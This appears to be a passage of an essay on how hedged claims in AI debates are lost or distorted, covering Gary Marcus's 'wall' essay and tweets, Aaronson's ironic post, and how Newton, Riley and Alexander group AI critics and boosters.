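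Hedges often get lost because people remember only the title. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* has an unhedged title, but in the essay Marcus wrote that researchers "may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. Williams links to the essay as an example of how people "confidently predict" that deep learning is about to hit a wall, which describes the title better than the argument.

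Aaronson had a similar problem in November 2026 with his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models, from a 2021 paper that described them as repeating text without understanding it. Aaronson meant the title ironically, but many people on social media attacked him for insulting the models that had just proved the hypothesis.

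Marcus complained in May 2026 that many people "misremember (or never read)" his 2022 essay. According to Marcus (2026), it argued that pure scaling would not lead to AGI and that AI would need symbolic tools. The essay does say that AI would "very likely" need symbolic tools. But Marcus has dropped his hedges about scaling. In Fortune, he wrote "I always knew it couldn't last forever" and then reprinted the original passage, which says only that the scaling laws "might not hold forever". This makes him look more far-sighted, whereas his opponents drop the hedges to make him look more wrong.

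Marcus has also used the word "wall" for different things, so it is understandable if readers are unsure what he meant deep learning was hitting. In April 2022, a month after the essay, he tweeted that "Compositionality *is* the wall", because DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red cube and a blue cube. The wiki page *Gary Marcus* preserves the tweet.

Marcus has also described past progress more generously in hindsight. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he wrote that few sceptics would deny the "rapid improvements" of 2020 to 2022, and that none had said there were no gains. His own record supports the second point, because in June 2022 he accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2. But he also saw "zero qualitative change" at the time.

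Misclassifying critics is just as common an error. Newton divided them into those who think that AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it "is real and dangerous". Marcus fits neither group because he considers LLMs both overrated and dangerous. Benjamin Riley replied to Newton in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, which proposes at least nine groups. Riley put Simon Willison among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who want to understand what the technology can do and enjoy finding its flaws. Willison agreed with the label.

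Marcus objected that Newton had equated a whole field with one man, and named 15 other critics the article had ignored. He said Alexander had used the same trick. But Marcus similarly groups boosters together. In May 2026, he wrote that people would soon forget they had argued against neurosymbolic tools "for a decade". Some had, and his 2022 essay names Hinton as a leading example. Alexander had been much less certain, and his 2022 forecasts imply a 24% chance that AGI would come from deep learning and also need the neurosymbolic methods that Marcus recommends.

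Alexander made this mistake with Vitor, too. In his 2025 post, he wrote that commenters had dismissed AI as a "stochastic parrot" and thought that following a prompt exactly would need an entirely new paradigm beyond LLMs, and he quoted Vitor as an example. But the quoted comment, about internal models of the world and how hard a true solution would be, contains neither claim. GPT-4o's success counts against what Alexander said the commenters believed much more clearly than it counts against what Vitor wrote.
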